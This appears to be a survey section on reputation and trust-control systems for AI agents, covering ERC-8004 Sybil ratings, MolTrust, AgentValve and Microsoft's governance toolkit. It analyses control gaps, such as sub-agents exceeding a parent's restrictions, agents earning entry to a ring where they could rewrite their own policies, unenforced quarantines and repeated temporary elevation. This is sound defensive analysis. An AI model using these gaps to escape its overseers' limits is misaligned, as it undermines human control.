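Xiong and colleagues estimated how many reviewers were Sybils by tracing who had funded their wallets. A new wallet can't pay gas until someone sends it some of the blockchain's own currency. They identified the first wallet to fund each reviewer, traced the funding further back where one reviewer had funded another, and flagged reviewers that shared a source. They also linked reviewers on different blockchains if the same address had funded them.

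They then removed all ratings from the flagged reviewers.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with at least one such rating | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Wallets that share a first funder may belong to unrelated people. When customers of a cryptocurrency exchange withdraw money to new wallets, the first payment to each wallet may come from the exchange's own account, so thousands of strangers can have the same first funder. Xiong and colleagues excluded smart contracts as funders because they are often shared infrastructure, but they describe no such exclusion for exchanges, which commonly pay out from ordinary wallets. Users of a platform that gives them a little money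 for gas could also share a first funder.

The method can also miss real Sybils, because an attacker could fund each false reviewer through a separate exchange or a smart contract. The true figures could therefore be higher or lower than these percentages. Zhang, Luo and Kate describe the flagged reviewers more cautiously, as participants in "candidate coordinated campaigns".

The reviewers' behaviour is stronger evidence in some cases. On BNB Smart Chain, a single source funded 20 reviewers who left 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of all ratings there. Of these ratings, 73 percent were for exactly 70 points, and the group submitted 6,295 of them within 24 hours. Independent exchange customers would be unlikely to behave like this. But the group rated only 312 agents, so it can account for less than a tenth of the 3,356 agents that lost all their ratings on this blockchain. The rest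 depend on other flagged reviewers, for whom the evidence may be weaker.

The clearest case on Base involved 80 wallets that one operator had funded through a smart contract. Each wallet gave ten agents 100 points, and all but one of the wallets then stopped all activity. The funding rule ignores smart contracts, so it would not have connected these wallets. The researchers connected them by tracing the payments behind the contract to the operator.

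Payment proofs should help test the method, because genuine customers are more likely to have one. On Base, however, flagged reviewers left 92.6 percent of the ratings with a claimed payment proof, the same share as among ratings without evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that a claimed proof means little, since a reviewer can write anything in that field. Yet 669 of these 770 ratings contained a payment number that the researchers could match to a real payment, in all but one case through the same escrow service. The reviewers may have paid accomplices or copied the numbers of other people's payments, which are public. Or they may have been paying customers whom the funding rule flagged by mistake.

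Among agents on Ethereum that still had ratings after the removal, the flagged ratings had raised the score by a median of 11 points. The increase was 15.9 points for agents with a valid file and a declared service, which customers would be most likely to choose. But on BNB Smart Chain, the flagged ratings had lowered scores by a median of 9.1 points. Automated scoring or an attempt to make the market look busy would explain that pattern better than a campaign to promote particular agents.

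Repeating the count without known exchange wallets would show how much they affect the percentages. Even if every reviewer flagged by the funding rule were honest, almost all ratings would still lack evidence, and anyone could add false ones for less than a cent on two of the three blockchains.

### The designers' reply

The designers acknowledge in their drafts that Sybil attacks can inflate an agent's reputation, and the contract's summary function requires callers to select which reviewers to include. The designers never recommended simply averaging all ratings. They see the standard's contribution as making ratings public in a common format, and they expect others to build systems that rate the reviewers so callers can filter out the bad ones.

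This is reasonable for a supplier that already knows some reviewers. If it trusts three wholesalers, it can ask for their ratings alone, and a thousand false ratings from other wallets will have no effect. The wholesalers have the same role as the pre-trusted peers in EigenTrust. But the supplier turned to a public registry because it knew nothing about the purchasing agent, and the wholesalers may never have dealt with that agent either. On Ethereum, rated agents have an average of two ratings each, so a search limited to a few trusted reviewers will usually return nothing.

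The systems that were supposed to rate reviewers did not exist when Xiong and colleagues did their study. Singh suggests filtering for ratings with payment proofs, but the caller has to check that the payment happened and went from the reviewer to the rated agent. Even then, an agent's owner can pay the agent from another wallet and get the money back, minus fees.

The mean of all ratings is therefore a fair test of what an unprepared reader can get from the registries today, but not of the standard as its designers intended it.

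### Proposed repairs

Xiong and colleagues sent their findings to the standard's proposers before publication and made six recommendations, which they have not yet built or tested.

1. Define one test for whether an agent is active, and hide inactive identities from searches.
2. Give every tag a unit, a range and a direction, and create one standard tag for an overall rating. A modified version of the registry by the developers of Nuwa already limits ratings to between 0 and 100.
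3. Replace the mean with a median or another average that resists extreme values, and limit the influence of each reviewer. One reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times.
4. Require evidence of a real dealing, such as a completed payment. If that is too strict at first, show how many ratings have evidence and how many do not.
5. Make influence more expensive as the stakes rise, either through a deposit that a dishonest reviewer loses or by giving more weight to reviewers who have paid more.
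6. Provide a standard filter for Sybils that limits the influence of each principal, whatever the number of its wallets.

A median alone would not be enough. If an agent has ten honest ratings, eleven false ones can set the median to any value in the permitted range, again for about three cents on Base. The third recommendation therefore needs the fourth, fifth or sixth to make false ratings scarce or expensive. AgentValve, by Zhang, Luo and Kate, instead limits how much money honest agents put at risk.

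Deposits and payment requirements would also affect honest reviewers. Someone who tried a free service and found it dangerous would have no payment to show, and might not want to risk a deposit to warn others. Showing the two kinds of rating separately would at least keep such warnings visible.

Xiong and colleagues' sixth recommendation is to group reviewers by their source of funds or by a verified identity. They would also extend the ban on rating one's own agent to every wallet in the owner's funding group. If the filter relied on funding alone, the ratings of all customers of one exchange might together count as one reviewer's, and a customer might be unable to rate an agent whose owner had withdrawn money from the same exchange. Verified identities would avoid both problems, but someone would have to check who the principals are, and the designers wanted a registry that works without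 such an authority.

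## MolTrust and AgentValve: evidence behind a rating

Almost all ERC-8004 ratings lack evidence of a real interaction, and one person can leave them from any number of wallets. To provide this evidence, MolTrust, a service of the Swiss company CryptoKRI, asks both parties to sign a record of what happened between them. AgentValve, a research prototype from October 2026, limits how much money honest agents can lose to such false identities rather than trying to detect them.

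### The four parts of MolTrust

*From Specification to Deployment* (Kroehl, 2026) describes MolTrust as it ran in April 2026. Kroehl works for the company, so this is the builder's own account.

The first part is a decentralized identifier (DID), a lasting name in a format from the web standards body W3C. It points to the agent's public key. If the agent changes its key, it keeps the name, and the old key stays on file so that others can still check old signatures. The workshop and its agent have separate identifiers.

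The second part is a credential in which the workshop states that the agent acts on its behalf. The credential can carry an Agent Authorization Envelope, a set of limits that software can check. The last column of the table shows what the workshop might write.

| Block | What it can state | The workshop's envelope |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Purpose, allowed and forbidden actions, resources, whether the agent may delegate | Buy bicycle parts but no electric motors; may delegate tyre orders |
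| Constraints | Days and hours, amounts, transactions per hour, countries, the other party's minimum score, tools | No extra check up to 200 euros, an extra check above that, a person's approval above 500; only suppliers that score 50 or more |
| Validity | Issuer, holder, start and end dates, where to check for revocation | From the workshop to this agent, until 31 December |

An agent may do only what the envelope expressly allows, and prohibitions override permissions. Every envelope must expire, and an agent can pass on only part of its own authority.

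The third part is the interaction record. In MolTrust's technical specification (2026), this record lists both agents, their field of work, the time and one of four outcomes: completed, partial, disputed or failed. The fourth part is a trust score from 0 to 100, which MolTrust computes with a published formula.

### One order under MolTrust

Suppose the purchasing agent wants to buy the brake pads for 80 euros. It looks up the supplier, whose score of 72 is above the envelope's minimum. It then presents its identifier and envelope, which the supplier verifies. The supplier also pays five cents to look up the agent's score, which is 65. Under its own rule, the supplier gives new customers with a score above 60 up to 100 euros of credit, so it ships the pads.

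After the workshop has paid, the agent writes an interaction record with the outcome "completed", signs it and sends it to the supplier. The supplier checks the signature and then signs the whole record, including the agent's signature. Either party can submit the doubly signed record to MolTrust's registry. The registry combines the hashes of many records into a single hash and publishes it on the Base blockchain. Kroehl calls this anchoring. Anyone who holds the record can later check that nobody has changed it.

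The two signatures prove that both key holders accepted the same account of the deal. The supplier cannot later claim the invoice was never paid, and the agent cannot invent a sale by a supplier that never signed.

The two signatures on a record do not prove that the parties are independent. Anyone can create two identifiers and sign both sides of an imaginary order without compromising any key. Kroehl argues that forging a record would require an attacker to compromise two separate keys, but this is true only if the attacker wants to implicate someone else's agent.

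The signatures are also weak evidence of quality. Both parties may sign "completed" a week before the brake pads start to squeal. To protect privacy, MolTrust forbids amounts of money in the hashed outcome data, so ten orders for 8 euros can leave the same evidence as ten orders for 800 euros.

Bad outcomes are harder to record than good ones. If the supplier had sent the wrong discs, the agent could write "disputed", but the supplier might refuse to sign. After a waiting period, which should be at least five minutes, the agent can submit the record with only its own signature. The scoring model gives such records less weight, so a party that has behaved badly can weaken the evidence by not responding.

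### The MolTrust score

In simplified notation, Kroehl's formula is

score = 0.6D + 0.3E + 0.1V + I − Q − 20S

with the result kept between 0 and 100.

- D comes from direct endorsements, which are signed statements by other agents that this one is reliable. Endorsers with high scores count for more, and an endorsement loses half its weight every 90 days.
- E reflects the reputation of agents one step further away, who endorsed the endorsers.
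- V is 10 points for each field in which the agent has endorsements, up to 30.
- I is a bonus of up to 10 points for interaction records.
- Q is a penalty for long inactivity.
- S is a penalty for signs of a Sybil attack.

If the purchasing agent has D = 70, E = 50, V = 30 and I = 5, with no penalties, its score is 42 + 15 + 3 + 5 = 65. Without any interaction records it would still have 60. The signed records, which are MolTrust's main improvement on open ratings, can directly add at most 10 points. An endorser can also cite them as the basis of its endorsement, but most of the score still consists of other agents' opinions.

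The registry publishes no score for an ordinary agent until three others have endorsed it. If the endorsements cover fewer than three fields, S is 10 and the agent loses 200 points, which leaves it at zero. Kroehl reasons that two accomplices can easily praise each other in one field but would find it hard to appear credible in three.

The three-field rule disadvantages specialists. If ten bicycle suppliers endorsed the purchasing agent for commerce, its score would still be zero. The registry also counts some types of credential as fields. This might help a specialist reach three, but it would also help an attacker. The specification lets anyone define new fields without registering them, and the V bonus counts them as distinct. If the three-field rule did the same, an attacker could make up the fields.

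A second test measures how much two agents' endorsers overlap. MolTrust divides the number of endorsers they share by the total number of different endorsers they have between them. If the result exceeds 0.8, S is this result times the number of endorsers times 0.5. Two agents with the same four endorsers get S = 1 × 4 × 0.5 = 2, so each loses 40 points, and a score of 65 drops to 25. With ten shared endorsers, each would lose 100 points, so two honest agents that serve the same ten customers could both end up with a score of zero. A patient attacker could avoid the penalty by giving each false agent a different mix of endorsers.

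MolTrust handles whitewashing better because it attaches violations to the principal's identifier as well as the agent's. A new agent from the same workshop therefore inherits them. The workshop could register a new identifier for itself, but it would have to earn endorsements from scratch.

Anyone who has the same endorsements and records can recompute the score to check the registry's arithmetic. But recomputing it cannot reveal a dishonest endorsement or a bad deal that neither side reported. Other services may also apply a different formula to the same evidence. They might reasonably drop the protection for the registry's first agents, called "seed" agents, whose scores cannot be pushed by any penalty below minimums of between 60 and 85.

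### Who changes the permissions

MolTrust leaves the decision to the relying party. It offers software that lets a service turn away agents below a minimum score, but the service has to install it and choose the minimum. If the purchasing agent's score fell from 65 to 25, the supplier might stop giving it credit, but the agent's envelope would stay the same.

The envelope can make one permission depend on the other party's score. If the supplier's score dropped below 50, the agent could no longer buy from it. The workshop would have set this rule when it signed the envelope, and the rule would not change.

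MolTrust can also monitor an agent from outside its program. A tool called Falco watches the agent's requests to the operating system and reports, for example, an attempt to write to a forbidden file. The report lowers the agent's score even if the agent tries to hide what it did. By April, this monitoring was running on one gateway. It doesn't work reliably if the operator gives the agent special privileges on the machine. The table of contents of MolTrust's June specification labels envelope enforcement "advisory".

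### Evidence from 54 agents

In April 2026, after two months of operation, MolTrust had 54 registered agents and 57 endorsements. An ordinary agent needs three endorsers before its score is published, so at most 19 of them could have had a published score. Kroehl also reports that MolTrust indexes 44,355 agents, but MolTrust only reads these agents' entries in the ERC-8004 registry, and the agents need not have any connection with it.

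The closest thing to an outside test covers the envelope but not the score. Five published test cases check rules such as whether a sub-agent can exceed its parent's authority, and a verifier from another project, qntm, gives the same results as MolTrust's software. This shows that two programs can read an envelope the same way.

Kroehl acknowledges that nobody outside the company had audited its security and that nobody had tried a Sybil attack on the registry, even as an exercise. The company chose the weights and thresholds from early experience and plans to compare alternatives once it has 200 agents. MolTrust's *Publications* lists a revised paper from June and a new version of the specification from October, so the design has changed since these figures were reported.

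### How AgentValve routes a payment

MolTrust's supplier takes a risk by shipping before it gets paid. AgentValve covers the opposite case, where the buyer pays first and may receive nothing. The buyer is therefore the relying party, and the seller's standing is what matters.

AgentValve expresses trust as an amount of money. Each agent extends a certain capacity to sellers it has bought from, and a buyer can pay a stranger only if a chain of such links connects them. The chain only determines whether the payment may go ahead, and the money goes directly to the seller.

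Suppose the workshop has bought from a wheelbuilder, which it trusts for 100 euros, and a wholesaler, which it trusts for 60. Both have bought from a parts supplier that the workshop doesn't know. The wheelbuilder trusts the supplier for 40 euros and the wholesaler trusts it for 30, so the workshop can pay the supplier at most 40 + 30 = 70 euros. An 80-euro order for brake pads fails, but a 50-euro order passes, with 40 euros through the wheelbuilder and 10 through the wholesaler.

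| Available capacity in euros | Before | Payment pending | After good feedback | After bad feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop to wheelbuilder | 100 | 60 | 100 | 60 |
| Wheelbuilder to supplier | 40 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Workshop to wholesaler | 60 | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| Wholesaler to supplier | 30 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| Workshop to supplier | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Most the workshop can pay the supplier | 70 | 20 | 120 | 20 |

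While the payment is pending, AgentValve reserves the capacity the payment used, so nobody else can rely on the same 50 euros of trust. Good feedback from the workshop releases the reservation and adds a direct link worth the amount it paid. Neutral feedback only releases the reservation, and AgentValve does the same if the workshop doesn't respond before a deadline. Bad feedback permanently destroys the reserved capacity.

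The outcome of one payment changes the limit on the next, and a smart contract rejects any payment above that limit, so no one has to interpret a score. This limit is separate from the workshop's own delegation, which AgentValve does not check.

### Why false identities gain nothing

Suppose the parts supplier is a fraud and creates 10,000 more shops, which all claim to trust each other with millions. A payment from an honest buyer to any of these shops still has to pass through the wheelbuilder's link of 40 euros or the wholesaler's link of 30, so honest buyers can have at most 70 euros at risk, however many shops there are.

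Zhang, Luo and Kate prove this for any network. They divide the agents into an honest group H and a dishonest group A. Let C be the total capacity of all links that lead from H to A, and F the most that honest agents could lose at that moment, through pending payments and any further payments the network would allow. Then

F ≤ C

The proof has two steps. First, every route from an honest buyer to a dishonest seller must cross from H to A at least once, so a payment of 50 euros uses at least 50 euros of C. Second, the contract checks and reserves capacity in one indivisible operation, so two payments cannot use the same part of C. New identities inside A add nothing to C, so they don't raise the limit.

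The proof assumes that the blockchain works correctly and that a few starting agents, called TrustRoots, are honest, like the pre-trusted peers in EigenTrust. It also assumes that honest buyers give feedback before the deadline and that someone releases expired reservations.

F also covers only one moment, so AgentValve limits how much a fraud can take at once but not its total over a year. In the example, a single honest delivery raises C from 70 to 120 euros, so a seller can build up trust and cheat later, as Jia Tan did. If a buyer doesn't notice a fraud before the deadline, the payment counts as neutral, the capacity returns, and the seller can take the same amount again.

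### Attacks by buyers

Bad feedback destroys trust, so a malicious buyer could use it to attack the network. The buyer first pays honest sellers and gives them good feedback, which creates links into the honest part of the network. It then sends payments along long routes through those links and complains about each payment, which removes capacity from every honest link on the route.

AgentValve limits routes to a maximum number of links, Hmax. Zhang, Luo and Kate prove that dishonest agents can destroy capacity worth at most Hmax − 1 times what they have paid honest agents. With a maximum of ten links, an attacker who has paid 100 euros could destroy up to 900 euros of trust. The attacker may get goods or refunds for its 100 euros, so the attack can cost it much less than that.

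In a test network built for the worst case, with Hmax at 16, the attack destroyed 15 times the payment. The paper's more careful accounting lowers the theoretical maximum to 14. In a network based on real payments, the attack destroyed an average of 3.1 times the payment with Hmax at 16 and 3.6 times with Hmax at 8, because narrow links further along the route limited it.

Even a small loss can do damage if it affects an important link. When the researchers removed the most important link from the network of real payments, they disconnected 12 percent of the connected pairs. Removing 50 of the 1,628 links disconnected half of the pairs. A malicious buyer can also block capacity by starting payments and letting each one wait until the deadline.

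### Experiments with AgentValve

Zhang, Luo and Kate tested a prototype on a local copy of an Ethereum-style blockchain. They compared it with two simple rules that let an agent receive more money as it gained more good ratings or as the total value behind those ratings rose. With 10,000 false identities, both rules allowed 10,000 times the original amount, while AgentValve's limit stayed the same. The researchers added the identities behind a fixed boundary, so the theorem already guaranteed this result. The test confirms that the program matches the proof, but it doesn't measure how easily a fraud could persuade honest buyers to trust it more.

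The tests of ordinary payments are more informative. The researchers built one network from all payments between owners of ERC-8004 agents on Ethereum from late January to early August 2026, excluding failed, empty and self-directed payments. This left 12,527 payments among 1,055 owners. The researchers assumed that every payment had gone well. They also generated a denser network of 8,192 agents, each linked to six others. The table shows how many of 100 test payments were routed.

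| Longest route and number of routes per payment | Real payments | Generated network |
|---|---|---|
| 2 links, 1 route | 13% | 0% |
| 6 links, 4 routes | 41% | 85% |
| 10 links, 8 routes | 50% | 100% |

In the network of real payments, 44 percent of the requests would have failed under any limits, because the links could not carry the amount. The researchers also chose only pairs with some connection between them, and fewer than 2 percent of all pairs in that network have one. The success rate for two owners picked at random would therefore be about 1 percent, at least until the market grows.

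Popular sellers are also difficult to pay because many buyers compete for the same links. In a generated network of 2,048 agents under heavy demand, only 10 percent of payments to busy areas went through when information about the links was four blocks out of date. The success rate rose to 37 percent when buyers could look for a new route and try again.

A payment over one direct link costs between 4 and 21 cents in fees, about three times as much as a plain transfer. Most payments would use a direct link in a market like the one in the data, where 87 percent of payments went to someone the payer had paid before. Longer routes cost more. To reduce fees, AgentValve searches for routes outside the blockchain and stores only a hash of the reserved amounts. Storing the hash cuts the fee by up to 41 percent compared with storing the amounts in full.

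### What honest newcomers pay

A new seller has no customers and therefore no links, but it can buy its first link from a TrustRoot for a non-refundable fee equal to the capacity it receives. To accept payments of up to 100 euros, the seller pays 100 euros. A fraudster who paid the same fee could use that capacity to steal 100 euros, which would only recover the fee.

This resembles the dues that Friedman and Resnick describe. An honest seller can spread the cost over many sales, because each successful payment frees the capacity for the next. But the seller has to find the money before earning anything, and a TrustRoot can refuse once it has used up its budget. If two customers want to pay 60 euros at the same time, one of them has to wait.

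Starting is easier for new buyers, who can make a first payment through a TrustRoot without any links of their own, as long as the TrustRoot has enough capacity towards the seller.

Some satisfied customers help a seller more than others. If the workshop praises the parts supplier, other buyers can use that link only if they can reach the workshop, which normally requires someone to have bought from it. The workshop may have such customers because it also repairs bicycles for money, but an agent that only buys cannot pass on its good opinion to anyone.

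### Signed records and limited trust

The two designs have different weaknesses. A fraudster with twelve fake customers can produce twelve flawless MolTrust records, each with two valid signatures. In AgentValve, those customers don't help the fraudster unless honest agents trust them. But AgentValve has no evidence of what happened in a deal. If a buyer receives the right brake pads and complains anyway, the seller loses its capacity and has no way to present a signed delivery note.

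A combined system could require a signed record before bad feedback takes effect, and could apply AgentValve's limits to whatever the records could not settle. It would still need a rule for sellers that refuse to sign.

*TrustChain Trust* (2026), an unfinished draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), already combines signed records with a limit on false identities. Each participant keeps its own chain of signed half-records, and two matching halves document one dealing. Software turns these dealings into a network and calculates how much trust can flow through it, much as in the example of the workshop and the parts supplier. It then multiplies the result by measures of how complete an agent's chain is and how varied its partners are. The draft expires on 11 December 2026 unless it is renewed.

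## Trust levels inside an organisation: Microsoft's toolkit and levels set by people

A company that runs its own agents registers them, keeps the records of their work and controls the systems they use. It therefore doesn't need a public registry to learn how they have behaved, and it can change an agent's permissions as soon as the record changes. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit makes these changes automatically, using a trust score. Other designs let people decide when to raise an agent's trust level, or use a few named states instead of a score.

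Microsoft released the toolkit in April 2026 as free, open-source software. *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* describes a policy engine that checks every action an agent attempts before it takes effect. Two other parts, AgentMesh and Agent Hypervisor, supply identities and scores and turn the scores into permissions. Microsoft's documents give conflicting numbers for both parts. The most authoritative documents are two official specifications, both version 1.0 drafts dated 17 May 2026, which all versions of the software are supposed to follow.

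### An agent and its sponsor

Under Microsoft's *AgentMesh Identity and Trust* (2026), every agent has a lasting identifier, a pair of cryptographic keys and a human sponsor who answers for what it does. If the bicycle workshop used the toolkit, its owner could register the purchasing agent under her own email address as its sponsor. The agent's credentials would expire after 15 minutes by default. Any sub-agent it created would inherit her address, so an investigator could trace a bad order back to her through several agents. The agent can change its keys without losing its record, because it signs the new key with the old one.

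The link to a person is weak, though. The software only has to check that the sponsor's address contains an @ sign, and it treats the sponsor as unverified by default. Microsoft recommends verifying sponsors before their agents can score above the middle tier, but does not require it.

The identity record also has no field for the language model. If the workshop replaces the model, the new one takes over the old one's score. A separate check might notice the change by comparing the agent's actions in the last hour with those of the past 30 days. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ:

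KL = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of recent actions that are of type i, and qᵢ is the share over the longer period. Suppose the purchasing agent's actions are normally 90 percent reading catalogues and 10 percent placing orders, but it now does both equally often. The result is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.51. This is just above the default threshold of 0.5, so the toolkit raises an alert. It would not detect a new model that ordered the wrong parts at the usual rate.

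### How the score moves

Scores run from 0 to 1,000, and a new agent starts at 500. The score has five inputs:

| Input | Weight |
|---|---|
| Compliance with the company's policies | 25% |
| Security, such as careful handling of credentials | 25% |
| Quality of output | 20% |
| Economical use of computing resources | 15% |
| Quality of dealings with other agents | 15% |

Each input changes when someone, or some monitoring software, reports a signal between 0 (bad) and 1 (good). Microsoft uses an exponential moving average with a smoothing factor of 0.1, which in its usual form is

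new value = 0.9 × old value + 0.1 × signal

If the agent's policy compliance is 0.8 and it breaks a rule, the value falls to 0.72. Policy compliance makes up a quarter of the total, so the agent loses 0.08 × 0.25 × 1,000 = 20 points. Recent conduct counts most. After 200 good signals, two bad ones would lower an input from close to 1 to 0.81, whereas the beta rule would still give 0.985. But seven more good signals would recover about half of the loss.

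The specification also has rules that change the total directly, with these default values:

- A good signal adds 5 points.
- An incident subtracts 100 points multiplied by its severity.
- Agents that have worked with the offender lose points too. At a severity of 1, a close partner one step away loses up to 15 points.
- Every hour without a good signal subtracts 2 points, down to a minimum of 100.

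### Decay during silence

Microsoft's reason for the last rule is that evidence about an agent becomes less reliable with age. In *Agent Governance Toolkit*, the Microsoft blogger mosiddi (2026) argued that an agent must keep showing that it deserves trust. This is sensible if the agent's model, tools or surroundings may have changed since its last job.

By default, however, the score falls by 48 points a day, so an agent needs a good signal every two and a half hours, day and night, to maintain it. If an agent pays suppliers once a month, its score would fall from 1,000 to the minimum of 100 in less than 19 days, however well it had done its job, while an agent that performed trivial tasks around the clock could keep a high score.

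Microsoft's *Trust Score Calibration Guide* has a much milder rule, under which the score does not decay for seven days and then loses 2 points a day. The guide also uses four inputs instead of five. The Rust version of the software, *agentmesh 3.1.0*, multiplies the score by 0.95 every hour by default. The table shows how each rule would change the score of an agent that finishes work on Friday evening with 700 points and does nothing for 60 hours.

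| Rule | Score on Monday morning |
|---|---|
| Specification of May 2026 | 580 |
| Calibration guide | 700 |
| Rust version 3.1.0, if no minimum applies | 32 |

The Rust version may be older than the specification, but a company adopting the toolkit would still need to check which rule its copy follows before relying on the scores.

### A ceiling for delegated agents

A sub-agent used to start with a trust score of 500, whatever its parent's score, and could rise to 1,000. A parent with a score of 300 could therefore get around its own restrictions by creating a sub-agent and letting it build up a higher score. Microsoft's *ADR 0016* (2026), a design decision record, closed this gap by capping the sub-agent's score at the parent's score at the time of delegation.

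Suppose the purchasing agent has 640 points when it creates the tyre agent. The tyre agent starts at 500 and can rise to 640 at most. If the tyre agent creates a warehouse agent while it still has 500 points, the warehouse agent can never exceed 500. The maximum depends on the parent's score when it delegated, so the tyre agent could outscore the purchasing agent if the purchasing agent's score later fell to 300. Microsoft accepts that this rule may hold back a capable child agent whose parent had a low score, and lets operators set a different maximum.

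The ceiling does not cover an agent that a person registers from scratch. Such an agent starts at 500 whatever happened to its sponsor's earlier agents, whereas MolTrust also attaches an agent's violations to its principal. The workshop's owner would gain little by deceiving her own system, but an employee in a large company might re-register a failing agent just to get it working.

### The four rings

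Processors reserve their most powerful instructions for the operating system and give ordinary programs fewer rights. Microsoft's *Agent Hypervisor Execution Control* (2026) applies this idea to agents with four execution rings, where a lower number means more power.

| Ring | Requirement | Actions | Network | Files | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Approval by a human engineer; no score is enough | Administration | Yes | All | 100 |
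| 1 | Score above 0.95, plus consensus | Actions that nobody can undo | Yes | All | 50 |
| 2 | Score above 0.60 | Actions that someone can at least partly undo | Approved addresses | Selected folders | 20 |
| 3 | None | Reading only | No | None | 5 |

The resource limits in the last three columns are defaults. The rings use an "effective score" between 0 and 1, which combines the agent's reputation with environmental factors. The specification does not define how to convert the 1,000-point scale to this score, or whose consensus an agent needs for Ring 1. Dividing by 1,000 would put the ring boundaries at 600 and 950 on the 1,000-point scale.

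A developer has to label each action as reversible or not. An order that the workshop can cancel within an hour would need Ring 2, but a payment that nobody can reverse would need Ring 1. An agent with 900 points could therefore order brake pads but not pay for them. Because it has at least 850 points, it could enter Ring 1 temporarily with a sponsor's attestation.

Microsoft's *ADR 0002* (2026) explains why the toolkit does not rely mainly on fixed job roles. A role such as "buyer" does not change when the agent's score falls, and it does not reflect whether someone can undo an action. Rings are coarser than roles, though, and cannot distinguish brake pads from electric motors. The workshop would therefore have to put its 500-euro limit in a separate policy, and a higher score would not change that limit.

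A month earlier, mosiddi described version 3.0.0 of the toolkit, which had different thresholds. An agent needed 900 points for Ring 0, 700 for Ring 1 and 400 for Ring 2. mosiddi wrote that new agents started in Ring 3, but their default score of 500 would have put them in Ring 2. More seriously, an agent could earn enough points to enter Ring 0, where it could change the policies that governed it. The May specification rules this out. Companies can set their own thresholds, so a ring number means little to an outsider who does not know the settings.

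### One agent's fall and recovery

The next table shows the purchasing agent crossing the boundary between Rings 2 and 3. It uses the May thresholds, the conversion by 1,000, and the direct bonuses and penalties without the moving average. The workshop reports a good signal for each successful search of its parts catalogue, and the searches are close enough together that decay between them does not matter.

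| Event | Change | Score | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday, 18:00 | | 700 | 2 |
| Monday, 6:00, after 60 hours of silence | −120 | 580 | 3 |
| Four successful searches | +20 | 600 | 3 |
| A fifth search | +5 | 605 | 2 |
| A policy violation with a severity of 0.5 | −50 | 555 | 3 |
| Ten more searches | +50 | 605 | 2 |

On Monday morning, the agent cannot place orders, although it has done nothing wrong. It lost more trust over the quiet weekend than it would have from a violation with a severity of 1. After the real violation, it regains the right to order by reading a catalogue ten times, but those readings give the workshop little evidence about how it will order.

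The agent may not need to wait, because Microsoft lets an agent with at least 500 points request temporary access to Ring 2, for five minutes by default and an hour at most. The specification sets no limit on repeated requests, so an agent that never exceeded 600 points could spend most of the day in Ring 2 unless the company added its own limit.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes a design in which agents regain trust more slowly. It sorts agents into tiers on a 100-point scale. An agent moves up only after its score has stayed more than five points above the bottom of the new tier for a whole measuring period. It moves down as soon as its score falls below the bottom of its current tier. On Microsoft's scale, the same margin would be 50 points, so the purchasing agent would need to hold a score of 650 for some time before it could order again.

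### Enforcement and tests

Microsoft acknowledges that its reference software records quarantines but does not enforce them, so a quarantined agent can keep working unless the company running it adds its own block. If the software cannot find an agent's score, it assumes 500, so an agent with 200 points would rise to 500 if its record were lost. The checks and the agent frameworks both run inside the Python interpreter. For high-security uses, Microsoft's *Architecture* therefore recommends running each agent in a separate container, which isolates it from other programs.

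Scores also affect which agents may work together. Under Microsoft's *AgentMesh Trust and Coordination* (2025), an agent by default accepts only partners whose score in the company's registry is at least 700. It ignores any score a partner claims for itself and rejects agents missing from the registry. Even a reliable agent from a supplier would therefore fail the check until someone registered it and it earned a high enough score.

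Microsoft reports more than 9,500 software tests. It has also measured the policy engine on 30 scenarios based on a list of security risks, but warns against treating those results as universal guarantees. Neither the launch post nor the architecture overview cites an independent test. Microsoft's tests can show that the software blocks a forbidden action, but they do not show that agents with 700 points behave better than agents with 500, which is the assumption behind the rings.

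### Levels attached to skills

A single score can give an agent too much freedom in work it has never done. Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *The Agentic Company OS*, propose attaching a trust level to each skill instead. Their company would keep its policies, customer summaries and work instructions as text files in Git, a system that records every change and who made it. People and agents would read the same files. Each skill has a file with one of four levels:

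| Level | What the agent may do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Draft actions but never carry them out | Use or ignore the drafts |
| Assist | Act after approval | Approve each draft |
| Autonomous-sampled | Act alone | Check a sample |
| Full | Act alone | Audit the records later |

The purchasing agent could reorder inner tubes at the full level but only draft proposals for new suppliers. A thousand correct orders for tubes would not give it the right to sign a contract. Some decisions, such as large refunds or hiring, would always need approval.

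Only a person can raise an agent's trust level, and no language-model agent may write to the field that holds it. A conventional program with fixed rules may lower the level after a serious decline in performance, and Git records the change. When an agent tries to act on an outside system, such as a payment service, ordinary code reads the level from a verified version of the file and blocks the action if the level is too low. An agent therefore cannot promote itself by editing its own copy of the file or by persuading another agent to do so.

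The level covers the skill but not the details of each action. If the agent may reorder tubes freely, this check would not stop an order for ten thousand of them, so the company would need a separate limit on amounts. The work instructions can also change after people have granted a level. Larsen and Moghaddam want agents to revise these instructions based on results, and they warn that an attacker could use a false result to steer a revision. They have no rule that resets the level after a revision, so a skill could remain at the full level after an agent had rewritten its instructions.

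*The Agentic Company OS* is a position paper that reports no deployment data, and its example customer file is invented. Larsen and Moghaddam suggest a trial in one department, which would start each skill at the shadow level and raise it one level at a time. Apart from an automatic cut after a serious decline, they do not specify how outcomes should change a skill's level, so the person who decides when to promote a skill has no rule for weighing its record.

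### Reliability or habit

Whoever decides whether to promote an agent will probably look at how often reviewers approved its drafts. That number can be misleading if reviewers have started approving drafts out of habit.

Suppose the purchasing agent drafts 200 orders and gets ten wrong. A careful reviewer catches nine of the mistakes, but a tired reviewer catches only one.

| Reviewer | Approved | Rejected | Beta score |
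|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 191 | 9 | 0.95 |
| Tired | 199 | 1 | 0.99 |

The agent is equally reliable in both cases, but it looks better under the less attentive reviewer. If approvals counted towards promotion, it would reach the full level sooner under that reviewer. The same would happen in Microsoft's toolkit if the workshop reported every approval as a good signal.

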